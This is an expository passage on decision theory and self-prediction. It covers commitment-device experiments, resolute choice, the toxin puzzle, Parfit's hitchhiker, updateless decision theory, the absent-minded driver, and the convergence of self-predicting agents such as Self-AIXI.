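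Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested whether people would accept such a restriction with nothing in return. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines and offered 710 of them, selected at random, an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client chose. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, and 202 of the 710 (28%) opened it. After a year, average savings in the group offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group, or about $8 a person. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account. The pattern for men was similar but not statistically significant.

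Averages like these can hide many failures. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) reports that half of the 202 clients made no further deposit after opening the account. Of the 62 who had chosen a target balance, only six reached it within a year.

John ran her own experiment in the Philippines with 913 people on low incomes. All of them received a savings plan and an ordinary account with a small opening balance. She then offered a randomly chosen half of them an account that required regular deposits, with a penalty for default that they set themselves. About 27% accepted. By their target dates, people who got the offer had saved an average of 585 pesos (about $14) more in the bank than the control group, which had saved 27 pesos on average. Yet 55% of those who opened the account defaulted and paid the penalty, which was roughly a day's wage. Four in five had chosen the smallest penalty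 allowed.

John's explanation is that many people know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it. Suppose a deposit costs 10 now and brings 15 later, and a person's β is 1/2. The deposit feels worth 7.5 to her, so she will make it only if skipping it carries an immediate penalty of at least 2.5. If she believes her β is 0.6, she expects the deposit to feel worth 9 and thinks a penalty of 1 will be enough. She sets it at 1 to keep some flexibility for emergencies, then skips the deposit and pays the penalty. A completely naive person would have refused the account and avoided the penalty. John's data fit this explanation: people who scored higher on her measure of sophistication were less likely to sign up, and less likely to default if they did. This result is uncomfortable for the prediction view because a more accurate self-model can leave an agent worse off until it is accurate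 enough.

People also take up commitments for reasons unrelated to self-prediction. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports a gym experiment with 1,248 participants, in which about half of those who accepted contracts to go more often also accepted contracts to go *less* often. Demand for the contracts fell when participants were made more aware of their own inconsistency, whereas the sophisticated model predicts that it would rise if awareness drives demand. Laibson (2015) calls commitment a "problematic prediction", since people outside experiments rarely seek out pure restrictions on their choices. Strotz had already suggested that people also pay to keep options open because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have.

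### When today's choice changes the forecast

O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated people know their own β exactly, so they learn nothing about themselves from what they do. Ainslie, a psychiatrist, studies people who are less sure. He treats a person's successive selves as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each wants to give in now and have the later ones hold out. The later selves can't punish an earlier one for giving in, but they can lose confidence in the plan and give in too. Ainslie argues that a dieter who eats one piece of chocolate loses her expectation of sticking to the diet, even though she gains no noticeable weight.

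Ainslie's account starts from ordinary hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a person chooses each week for five weeks between 6 at once and 10 a week later, and divides each reward by 1 plus the delay in weeks. If she considers only this week, the larger reward is worth 5 to her, so she takes the 6. If she has to choose once for all five weeks, the smaller rewards are worth 13.7 in total and the larger ones 14.5, so she chooses the larger ones. Ainslie reports an experiment by Kirby and Guastello in which students making weekly choices of this kind about money and pizza were much more patient when they chose for all five weeks at once. Rats choosing between amounts of sugar water showed the same pattern.

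But in everyday life nobody makes her choose once for all five weeks, and the plan she likes best is to take 6 today and wait in the other four weeks, which is worth 15.5. She needs a reason to think she can't have that. Let r be the probability that she will wait in each later week if she waits today, and s the probability if she gives in today. Waiting today costs her 1, the difference between 6 and 5. Waiting in all four later weeks, instead of giving in each time, is worth 1.8 to her now. She should therefore wait today if

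1.8 · (r − s) > 1

which means that today's choice must shift her forecast by more than about 56 percentage points. Over ten weeks the same calculation gives about 28 points, so a longer series gives her more reason to resist.

Under the formula, certainty does not help her wait. If she is sure she will give in every week from now on, r and s are both 0, and if she is sure she will always wait, they are both 1. Either way, a lapse today would not change what she expects to do later. O'Donoghue and Rabin make the related point that people can learn from their past restraint only if they don't already know their own β. If she is unsure, a lapse makes another more likely as well as revealing a weakness she already had, because her later self remembers it, expects less of the plan, and so has less to lose by giving in again.

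There is little direct evidence for this mechanism, and Ainslie says it is hard to test experimentally. In the closest result he cites, Kirby and Guastello's students became moderately more patient when the experimenters suggested that each week's choice predicted the later ones.

### Pessimism that proves itself right

If forecasts affect actions in this way, an agent can fail because it expects to. A dieter who thinks her diet will fail sees little point in refusing chocolate, eats it, and then has better grounds for her pessimism. Ainslie describes sudden cravings similarly. A recovering addict sees a reminder of the drug and thinks he might lapse. That thought arouses his appetite, which makes a lapse more likely and arouses the appetite further. Someone on the choice view would see this as a good reason not to forecast one's own behaviour at all, because the agent predicts accurately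 but would have done better by assuming it would resist.

Ainslie's own account suggests the reply that the same feedback can work in the agent's favour. A dieter who predicts that she will resist temptation expects more from her diet, so she has more to lose by giving in and is more likely to resist. If an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast would each come true once she believed it, accuracy gives her no reason to prefer the pessimistic one, because the prediction view only rules out forecasts that would turn out false.

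But the dieter can't adopt the hopeful forecast merely because it would be useful. Ainslie quotes J. M. Russell on a seasick passenger who has heard that looking at the horizon helps. It doesn't work if he looks in desperation, because his desperation is a sign that he is about to be sick. The dieter needs some evidence that she will resist, and one way to get it is to start with a choice where she gives up little by resisting. In the five-week example, if this week's smaller reward were 5.2 instead of 6, she would give up only 0.2 by waiting. She would wait even if she thought today's choice would shift her forecast by as little as 12 percentage points, and she would face the next temptation with a better record.

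## The case for choosing a whole policy and keeping to it

A dieter who predicts her own behaviour needs evidence that she will resist chocolate before she can plan on resisting it. On the policy view, she decides once how to act whenever chocolate is on the table, and later refuses it because of that decision. An agent that can do this is *resolute*. Unlike a sophisticated agent with a commitment device, a resolute agent keeps to its plan even though it could still depart from it.

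### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen set out the theory of resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He argues mainly against a principle called *separability*. When a decision is drawn as a tree, separability requires the agent, at each point it reaches, to choose among the remaining branches as it would if they had been the whole problem from the start. Strotz's consistent planning relies on this principle. McClennen holds instead that what an agent should do at a given point can depend on the plan it followed to get there.

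The film problem shows what an agent gains by keeping to a plan. The sophisticated person uses her coupon on the first film, worth 3. A resolute person with the same present bias plans in week 1 to see the last film, which is worth 6.5 to her at that point. In week 3 she passes up a film worth 8 to wait for the last one, which still feels worth only 6.5, so by that evening's standards she loses 1.5. But if she had planned like the sophisticated person, she would have had no coupon left by then, so even in week 3 she is better off with the plan.

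*Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen, 1993) applies the same reasoning to groups. On the standard theory, people must regard any rule as a "maxim", a guideline with no authority of its own. McClennen argues that this leaves them with a second-best outcome, although they would all gain by treating the rules as real constraints.

Plans can matter even when preferences never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every step looks worth taking. But at setting 1,000 he would be in excruciating pain and would rather have stayed at 0. He can plan to stop at setting 50, keeping $500,000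 and avoiding that pain, but the plan works only if he stops there even though setting 51 looks better.

Critics reply that resolute plans aren't feasible, because when the time comes an agent will choose as it would have chosen without a resolution. For people this is partly an empirical question, and the high default rate in John's savings experiment gives the critics some support. The objection is weaker for software, since a designer can build an agent that looks up its actions in a stored policy. That leaves open whether an agent that can reconsider has any good reason to keep to its plan.

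### Bratman on plans that resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, starts from the usefulness of planning. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009), he describes how people settle on partial plans in advance and fill in the details later, which lets them organise their own activities and coordinate with other people. Plans can only do this if people don't constantly reconsider them.

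Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, asks whether this usefulness can justify keeping to a plan in the face of temptation. His example is someone who likes to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. During dinner, she briefly prefers having a second glass, just this once, to stopping. Bratman asks whether she can still rationally refuse it when she is clearly aware of this preference and is reconsidering whether to stop at one.

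Bratman starts with a default in favour of the earlier policy. The default puts the burden of proof on changing course, but it doesn't count as an extra reason for the policy. If it did, people could create reasons to do things by deciding to do them. Normally her present ranking would override the default, and ignoring that ranking would be what he calls "policy worship". But if she knows that she would later regret drinking the second glass and would be glad to have refused it, her present ranking no longer overrides the default, and the policy stands.

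Bratman also argues, without relying on regret, that her policy has a better claim to represent where she stands than her preference for the second glass does. The policy organises her thought and action over many evenings, while the preference concerns only this one.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast this with "strong resolution", under which only her ranking at the time of the resolution counts. The notes object that this makes her like a machine locked into its plan. Bratman's regret condition avoids the problem because it considers how she will see things at the end. It also limits which plans he can defend, since an agent is not always glad to have kept a profitable promise.

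### Offers that a re-deciding agent cannot take up

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money tomorrow morning if a brain scanner detects at midnight tonight that you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it, and you are free to change your mind after you're paid. The contract forbids hypnosis and outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

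A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, so you have an excellent reason to form the intention. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know tonight that you will see it this way, so you expect not to drink, and you can't sincerely intend something you expect not to do. You also can't form the intention tonight and plan to drop it in the morning, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concludes that reasons for action constrain our intentions much as evidence constrains our beliefs.

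*Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure with higher stakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. She can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000. If the agent promises to pay, its expected loss depends on what it would do in the city:

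Would pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990

Would refuse: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

Once in the city, the agent saves $1,000 by refusing to pay. On the choice view, the agent assumes in the desert that it will take this better option, and on the prediction view, it forecasts that it will. Either way, it expects to refuse, so its promise to pay is a lie and the driver will probably leave it behind. Conditioning on the action doesn't help, because an agent in the city already knows that the driver rescued it.

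Bellman's principle gives the wrong plan here, because replacing "pay" with "refuse" saves the agent $1,000 at the last step but cuts its chance of reaching that step from 99% to 1%.

### Gauthier on assurances

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) argues that a rational agent can make such promises, because keeping them is rational. Gauthier adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. The first farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his crops are in, he has nothing to gain from helping. He is also a poor liar, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If he decides afresh when his neighbour's crops are ripe, he won't help. Both know this, so each harvests alone.

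To give a sincere assurance, the farmer must believe that he will have sufficient reason to help when the time comes. A reason to help isn't sufficient if he knows that a better reason not to help will outweigh it, and he can't rely on a strong reason that he foresees will be weak in two weeks. Gauthier concludes that the farmer needs a different account of what makes an action rational.

On Gauthier's account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible. We count both the actions it leads to and the actions it makes possible, such as sincere promises. An action is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it, even if another action would be better for the agent from that moment on.

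This doesn't oblige anyone to keep foolish promises. Gauthier's test is whether the agent, when the time comes to keep its word, expects to be better off keeping it than if it had given no assurance at all. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that he needs the day to prepare for an important interview. He would have been better off promising nothing, so he may break his word. Now suppose he offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. If the object is worth $100 to him, he should pay, because he is no worse off than if he had made no offer. If a buyer reneged whenever he later thought his offer too high, nobody who knew this would sell to him.

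The farmer passes this test by helping, and the hitchhiker passes it by paying. The person offered the toxin passes by drinking it, since a million dollars with a day's illness is better than neither.

### Once the benefit is secured

By the time the farmer has to help, his own crops are in. His promise has already secured his neighbor's help, so helping in return would take effort and gain him nothing. An objector can accept everything Gauthier says about the value of being trustworthy and still deny that helping is rational. On this view, the farmer has good reason to become someone who will irrationally keep his word.

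Gauthier admits that this position is consistent, but complains that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when an alternative account doesn't. He imagines that you could spend the night strapped to a couch with a timed device that would release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, the objector would agree that you should do it. Gauthier asks why it would then be irrational to make up your mind to drink the toxin, which gets you the same money without the uncomfortable night.

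The objector can reply that someone who has only made up her mind, unlike someone strapped to a couch, still has to choose in the morning to pick up the glass, and the objection is to that act. Gauthier's example shows that being able to make up your mind is valuable, which nobody disputes.

McClennen replies that the objector has assumed separability by judging the act as though there had been no plan behind it. The farmer who helps is still better off than if he always decided afresh, since he would then have had to harvest alone. But an objector will point out that harvesting alone is no longer one of the farmer's options, and will ask why he should compare helping with it.

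The two sides agree about which agent ends up richer, but disagree about whether the word "rational" applies to single acts or to ways of deliberating. The point they agree on may be enough for someone designing an agent, who doesn't have to decide whether each resulting act is rational.

Bratman agrees with the objector about the toxin. His regret condition supports refusing the second glass of wine, but it doesn't support drinking the toxin, because someone who drinks it will be ill and wish she had left it.

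### Updateless and functional decision theory

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes it unnecessary to give past plans any authority. The agent assesses its policies using the beliefs it had before it observed anything. Let w be a possible world, P(w) its original probability, and U(w, π) the value of what happens in w if the agent's policy is π. The agent chooses

π* = the policy π with the highest Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

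and does whatever π* prescribes for the observations it has made. U includes the effects of other people's forecasts of π, so it counts the driver's decision to offer a lift. An agent that repeats the calculation in the city gets the same answer as it got in the desert, because it uses the same probabilities both times. It pays because paying is part of the best policy, whether or not it ever made a promise.

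New information still affects what the agent does, since a policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. But it doesn't affect the probabilities the agent uses to compare policies. In ordinary planning, by contrast, an agent updates its beliefs and then looks for the best way to continue.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* reaches similar results by a different method. An agent using it treats its decision as the output of a computation that may run in several places, and intervenes on that output, whereas a causal decision theorist intervenes on the physical act. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on the same computation, so changing the output changes the forecast too, and the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion case, the lesion doesn't depend on the computation, so the agent smokes.

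The theory has a serious gap. To compare two outputs, the agent must work out what would follow if a computation produced a result it does not actually produce, and there is no general account of how to do this. It is also unclear how similar a predictor's model has to be to the agent to count as the same computation.

### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has already reached the city, but in *counterfactual mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, the agent who pays gets nothing in return. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on tails. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. The agent learns all this after the coin has landed tails.

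Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, while refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying loses $100 in every world that the agent still considers possible. The accounts give different verdicts:

| Approach | Drink the toxin? | Pay the driver in the city? | Pay $100 after tails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh calculation | No | No | No |
| Bratman's regret condition | No | No | No |
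| Gauthier's test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Updateless decision theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Applied to this one payment, Gauthier's test implies that the agent should refuse, because it would now be better off if it had never been disposed to pay. An updateless agent ignores that comparison and treats the loss on tails like the premium on an insurance policy that didn't pay out.

The analogy is imperfect, because people usually buy insurance before they know whether they will need it. This agent hears about the game only after losing, so it never accepted the risk. Defenders reply that if the agent could have chosen its decision rule in advance, it would have chosen one that pays in such cases. That is a good argument for building an agent this way if it is likely to meet many such predictors, but a weaker one for paying in a single case that nobody foresaw.

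The verdict also depends heavily on the agent's original beliefs. Suppose the agent had given equal weight to meeting a different predictor that rewards agents who would *refuse* this request. The possible gains would then cancel out, and the agent should refuse. An updateless agent would keep that weighting even after learning which predictor it had met. If its original beliefs were badly wrong, the agent could not fully correct the resulting policy through experience.

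### The absent-minded driver

An agent's plan can affect its situation even when nobody else forecasts it. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4. Leaving at the first exit takes him to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. The LessWrong page *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* compares this to Newcomb's problem, except that the two decisions match because of the driver's poor memory rather than an outside predictor.

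Since he can't tell the exits apart, he has to use the same rule at both. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

V(p) = 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit, as he knew he would. If he made this journey many times, he would reach the first exit every time and the second on two journeys out of three. Three-fifths of the exits he reached would therefore be first exits, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first one. Suppose he reconsiders p and assumes that his new choice will apply now and at any later exit. He calculates

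0.6 · (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 · (4 − 3p)

where 4 − 3p is the value of continuing with probability p when he is already at the second exit. This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. He seems to have a reason to change his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things as before.

If he follows this reasoning at every exit, he uses p = 1/3 at both and averages 1 instead of 4/3. His probability of 3/5 is also no longer correct, because it assumed that he continues two times out of three. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only value of p he would not want to revise is 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

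The result is different if he treats his behaviour at the other exit as a prediction. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 if he reaches another exit, whatever he does now:

Leave now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Continue now: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. If he expected to continue less than 2/3 of the time, he would prefer to continue now, and if he expected to continue more often than that, he would prefer to leave. The best advance plan is therefore also the only prediction about his own behavior that he has no reason to act against.

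Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, conclude that there is no paradox. They argue that at an exit the driver controls only what he does there, so he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. *The Forgetful Passenger*, their companion paper, restates their finding that the decision that is best when planning is also best when acting. Piccione and Rubinstein had already presented this solution, and credited discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. They proved that in any decision of this kind, an agent that takes its other choices as given has no reason to depart from the best advance plan.

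But Piccione and Rubinstein don't accept that this is the only correct way to reason. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why the driver should believe that a change of action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They also describe a version in which he can control what he does at both exits. A program tells him to continue with probability 2/3, then offers to replace itself permanently with one that uses another probability, such as 1/3. If he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, he should accept. Yet if he always accepts, he does so at the first exit and never sees the offer again. So whenever he sees the offer, he is certain to be at the first exit, where 2/3 is the better choice.

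Some of the disagreement is about the figure of 3/5. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox arises only if the driver assigns probabilities by counting every exit he would reach. If he instead divides the probability of each whole journey among the exits on it, his plan is worth 4/3 at an exit, just as it was at the start. Piccione and Rubinstein object that in similar problems, an agent who assigns probabilities this way will accept a series of bets that loses money on average.

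Wei Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) avoids the issue by having the driver recalculate the original plan at each exit. An updateless driver maximises 4p − 3p² every time and gets p = 2/3, without needing to know how likely he is to be at the first exit. In the comments, Dai concedes that this isn't very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

The example gives the prediction view some support, since the driver goes wrong by treating his behaviour at both exits as a single open choice. But prediction alone does not always lead to the best plan. Suppose an agent moves left or right twice and forgets its first move before making the second. Two moves to the right are worth 2, two to the left are worth 1, and one of each is worth 0. If the agent predicts that it will go left at the second move, it should go left at the first. If it believes it went left at the first,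 it should go left at the second. Its prediction is accurate and neither move is a mistake given the other, but it gets 1 when it could have had 2. It finds the better plan only by comparing pairs of moves, as an agent on the policy view does before it starts.

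## Agents that learn a model of their own behaviour

The agents in the examples so far already had a forecast of their own behaviour. Reinforcement learning theorists have designed agents that learn one by observing their own actions, and have tried to prove that these agents end up acting as well as agents that plan every step. Whether they do depends on what they believe they would do in situations they never enter.

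### Self-AIXI

The best-known agent of this kind is Self-AIXI. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed it in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), partly to explain the success of the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero. Those programs search ahead for good moves and train a neural network to predict which moves the search will pick. The network then guides later searches. Self-AIXI goes further and replaces nearly all of the search with prediction.

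Like AIXI, Self-AIXI has a weighted mixture of possible environments, which gives it P(e | h, a). It also has a weighted mixture of policies that it might be running, and this mixture is its self-model:

m(a | h) = Σ_π w(π | h) · π(a | h)

Here w(π | h) is the weight on policy π after history h. When the agent does a and observes e, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

w(π | hae) = w(π | h) · π(a | h) / m(a | h)

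Policies that gave the action a high probability gain weight, and the others lose weight. Observations change the weights on environments but not on policies.

Self-AIXI chooses its actions by the prediction view's rule, calculating F from this learned forecast. It only has to estimate the value of carrying on as it expects to, which Catt and colleagues say is usually easier than finding its best future actions.

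An agent like this can still improve on its habits. The best available action is at least as good as the average of the actions the self-model predicts, so each choice is a small improvement. The self-model then learns from that choice, and if its class of policies is rich enough, it can also learn the pattern of improvement and predict more of it. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

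If the self-model were accurate in every situation, including those the agent never reaches, F would equal C, as in the first section, and the agent would lose nothing by planning one step ahead. Any loss therefore comes from errors in the self-model.

### A forecast the agent never tests

Suppose Self-AIXI is offered the two-stage job from the first section again and again. It believes it is running one of two policies, which start jobs equally often. One finishes 95% of the jobs it starts and the other finishes 5%. The agent gives the persistent policy a weight of 1/6, so its probability of finishing is

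q = 1/6 × 0.95 + 5/6 × 0.05 = 0.2

Starting is then worth −2, and the agent declines.

If it did start, it would finish, because at the second stage it would choose 10 over −5. But it never starts. Both policies are equally likely to decline, so it can't learn from declining which one it is running. Its q stays at 0.2, and it earns 0 on every job when it could earn 10.

Finishing a single job would break the pattern. It would raise the weight on the persistent policy from 1/6 to 0.79 and q to 0.76, so starting would be worth about 6.4.

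Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives an example with the same structure. An agent wants to reach another island but would much rather stay put than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink, and it isn't certain that it won't. That doubt can keep it from ever jumping in and finding out that it would swim.

Unlike the pessimistic dieter's forecast, which came true because she acted on it, this agent's forecast is false, but nothing the agent does will ever contradict it. Overconfidence is easier to correct, because an agent whose q is too high starts jobs, sees itself abandon them, and lowers q. Some of the language models that Barkan and colleagues studied learned from failure in much the same way.

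### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself and its beliefs about the world are separate. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues have a single mixture over "universes". A universe, λ, assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its observations. Writing ρ for the weighted average of all the universes, the agent updates its weights twice at each step:

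After acting: w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

After observing: w(λ | hae) = w(λ | ha) · λ(e | ha) / ρ(e | ha)

The agent's self-model is ρ(a | h), and its model of the environment is ρ(e | ha). Because the agent updates after acting, its own action can change its beliefs about the rest of the world. In the terms of the first section, it conditions on its actions.

The agent can also learn about itself by watching others. Suppose it can see a second copy of the same software working on similar jobs. The agent gives a weight of 1/6 to a universe in which every copy finishes 95% of the jobs it starts, and 5/6 to one in which every copy finishes 5%. When it sees the other copy finish a job, its own q rises from 0.2 to 0.76, so it starts the next job it gets. Self-AIXI with the two policies above would learn something about the other copy but nothing about itself. Meulemans and colleagues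 argue that such links between agents are common, because agents often share an origin (such as the same base model) or arrive at similar solutions to similar problems.

They describe two ways for an embedded agent to choose its actions. One is the *embedded best response*, the policy with the highest value when observations follow ρ(e | ha). To find it, the agent replaces its self-model with each policy it is considering, so it doesn't use its forecast of its own later actions. This is the choice view, except that the agent conditions on its actions instead of intervening on them. The method requires ρ to give every possible history a probability above zero, which the agent can ensure by including among its hypotheses a universe where everything happens at random.

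The *k-step planner* treats its next k actions, counting the present one, as choices and all later ones as predictions. Leaving out discounting:

Q₁(h, a) = Σₑ ρ(e | ha) · ( u(e) + F(hae) )

Qₖ(h, a) = Σₑ ρ(e | ha) · ( u(e) + maxₐ′ Qₖ₋₁(hae, a′) )

With k = 1, this is the same rule as Self-AIXI's, applied to coupled beliefs. In the two-stage job with q = 0.2, the one-step planner assigns a value of −2 to starting the job, so it declines. The two-step planner treats finishing as its own choice, so it assigns a value of 10 to starting, and it starts and finishes the job. Its self-model then learns that it finishes jobs.

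Longer jobs can trap a two-step planner too. Suppose a job has many steps, abandoning it at any point carries a penalty of 5, and the agent expects to carry on with probability 0.8 at each step it predicts rather than chooses. It starts the job if its chance of getting through all the predicted steps is above 1/3. That chance is 41% for four predicted steps and 32.8% for five, so the agent accepts at most four. A one-step planner therefore starts jobs of up to five steps, and a ten-step planner starts jobs of up to fourteen.

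Experience with short jobs may help the agent take on longer ones. If it often sees itself carry on, its estimate of 0.8 should rise. Meulemans and colleagues describe a similar process, in which the self-model first learns to predict the results of k-step planning. Planning k steps ahead of those predictions then amounts to planning 2k steps, and so on. They show that, under additional assumptions, a planner with any k converges to full planning. But the self-model has to generalize from the situations the agent reaches to those it has avoided.

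### Fitting the agent into its own beliefs

An embedded agent's forecasts converge to the truth if its prior gives positive weight to the universe it is in. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer named this condition the *grain of truth* in 1993. Meulemans and colleagues apply the standard convergence theorem to agents that predict themselves. The theorem covers forecasts of the agent's own actions and those of other agents, even if everyone's behaviour keeps changing. The initial weight can be tiny, because the bound on an agent's total prediction error grows with the logarithm of 1/weight. The bound is only about twice as high for a weight of one in a million as for one in a thousand.

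However, the theorem only guarantees accurate forecasts of what actually happens. An agent that always declines the job can learn to predict perfectly that it will decline, and still be wrong about what it would do after starting. Giving the right policy some weight doesn't help, because a policy that always declines but would abandon the job if it started predicts exactly the same history as the right one.

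A prior that meets the condition is also hard to construct. The true universe includes the agent, and the agent's behaviour depends on its prior. If a designer adds the agent's current policy to the prior, the agent may switch to a new policy that the prior lacks. AIXI has a version of this problem because its mixture covers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour is too complex for that, so the mixture excludes any environment that contains another AIXI.

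Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine what can go wrong if a designer ignores the problem. Their "joint AIXI" treats its whole history, including its actions, as the output of an unknown program, and plans using the resulting predictions. Since no program in its class generates its actions, they analyse worst-case action sequences. In one very simple environment, each observation is a copy of the action just taken. For some action sequences, joint AIXI never learns to predict these observations reliably, although standard AIXI's mixture learns to do so easily.

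The result is weaker than it sounds. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment, but they leave random environments as an open problem. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the troublesome sequences.

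Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, offer a more complete solution. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can query about the behaviour of programs, including ones that query the same device. For example, a program might use it to check whether another program will output 1 with a probability above 1/2. If a program checks this about itself and then does the opposite of the answer, a definite yes or no would be wrong. The oracle can instead answer yes or no at random, with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and at that threshold neither answer is an error.

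No ordinary program can do everything such a device does. But some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answers, although nobody can tell how close the guesses are at any time.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses reflective oracles to repair part of the theory of Self-AIXI. Catt and colleagues had assumed that the agent's own policy is among those it considers, but gave no class of policies for which this is true. The class of all policies computable with a reflective oracle satisfies the assumption, because a version of Self-AIXI built on that class belongs to it.

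The same work points out that one of the original paper's equations for the value of an action mistakenly weights the possible policies without first updating on that action. Taken literally, the equation would make Self-AIXI intervene on its present action instead of conditioning on it. In the first section's example of persistent and flighty agents, starting was worth −0.5 under intervention and about 3.4 under conditioning.

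Meulemans and colleagues extend the oracle method to universes that contain the agent. They also construct an alternative called the "reflective universal inductor", which can reason about programs that use that same predictor.

Reflective oracles reduce the difference between Self-AIXI and embedded agents. Wyeth argues that, with these oracles, separate mixtures and a single joint mixture assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor. For example, a rich class of policies includes some that imitate what another copy has done, so Self-AIXI can eventually learn that it resembles the other copy. Separate beliefs give such links a lower initial probability but don't rule them out. The difference matters most when the agent has little evidence, as in a situation it meets only once.

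### Does self-prediction end up as good as planning?

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but they need a second assumption, which they call being "sensible off-policy". It concerns the gap between the best value the agent could achieve from a history and the value its self-model forecasts. Roughly, it requires that if the agent took the action leading to the largest gap, that gap would be only slightly larger than the one on the path it actually follows (at most about 11% larger with a discount factor of 0.9).

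The two-stage job violates this assumption. After the agent declines, the gap is 0 because there is nothing left to gain. After it starts, the best achievable value is 10 and the forecast is −2, so the gap is 12.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it is "inscrutable and essentially assumes the conclusion", since in the island example it amounts to knowing that one would swim without having jumped in. The reflective-oracle repair does not address this problem. The researchers who proposed it noted in 2025 that nobody had shown the assumption to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

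Without an assumption of this kind, the convergence claim is false. Meulemans and colleagues use a self-model that is both dogmatic and pessimistic to prove that Self-AIXI and k-step planners do not always converge to optimal planning. The problem resembles Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, except that the agent expects its own behaviour, rather than its environment, to cause bad outcomes. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent would be close to optimal if its beliefs were close enough to an accurate forecast of its own behaviour. He later marked the proof as broken, because the agent can still underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

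### Exploration as a repair

An agent that sometimes acts at random will eventually start a job. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) modify Self-AIXI so that it picks an action at random with a small fixed probability and otherwise takes the action it considers best. They prove that this agent becomes nearly optimal without the off-policy assumption, though its own policy must still be in the class of policies it considers.

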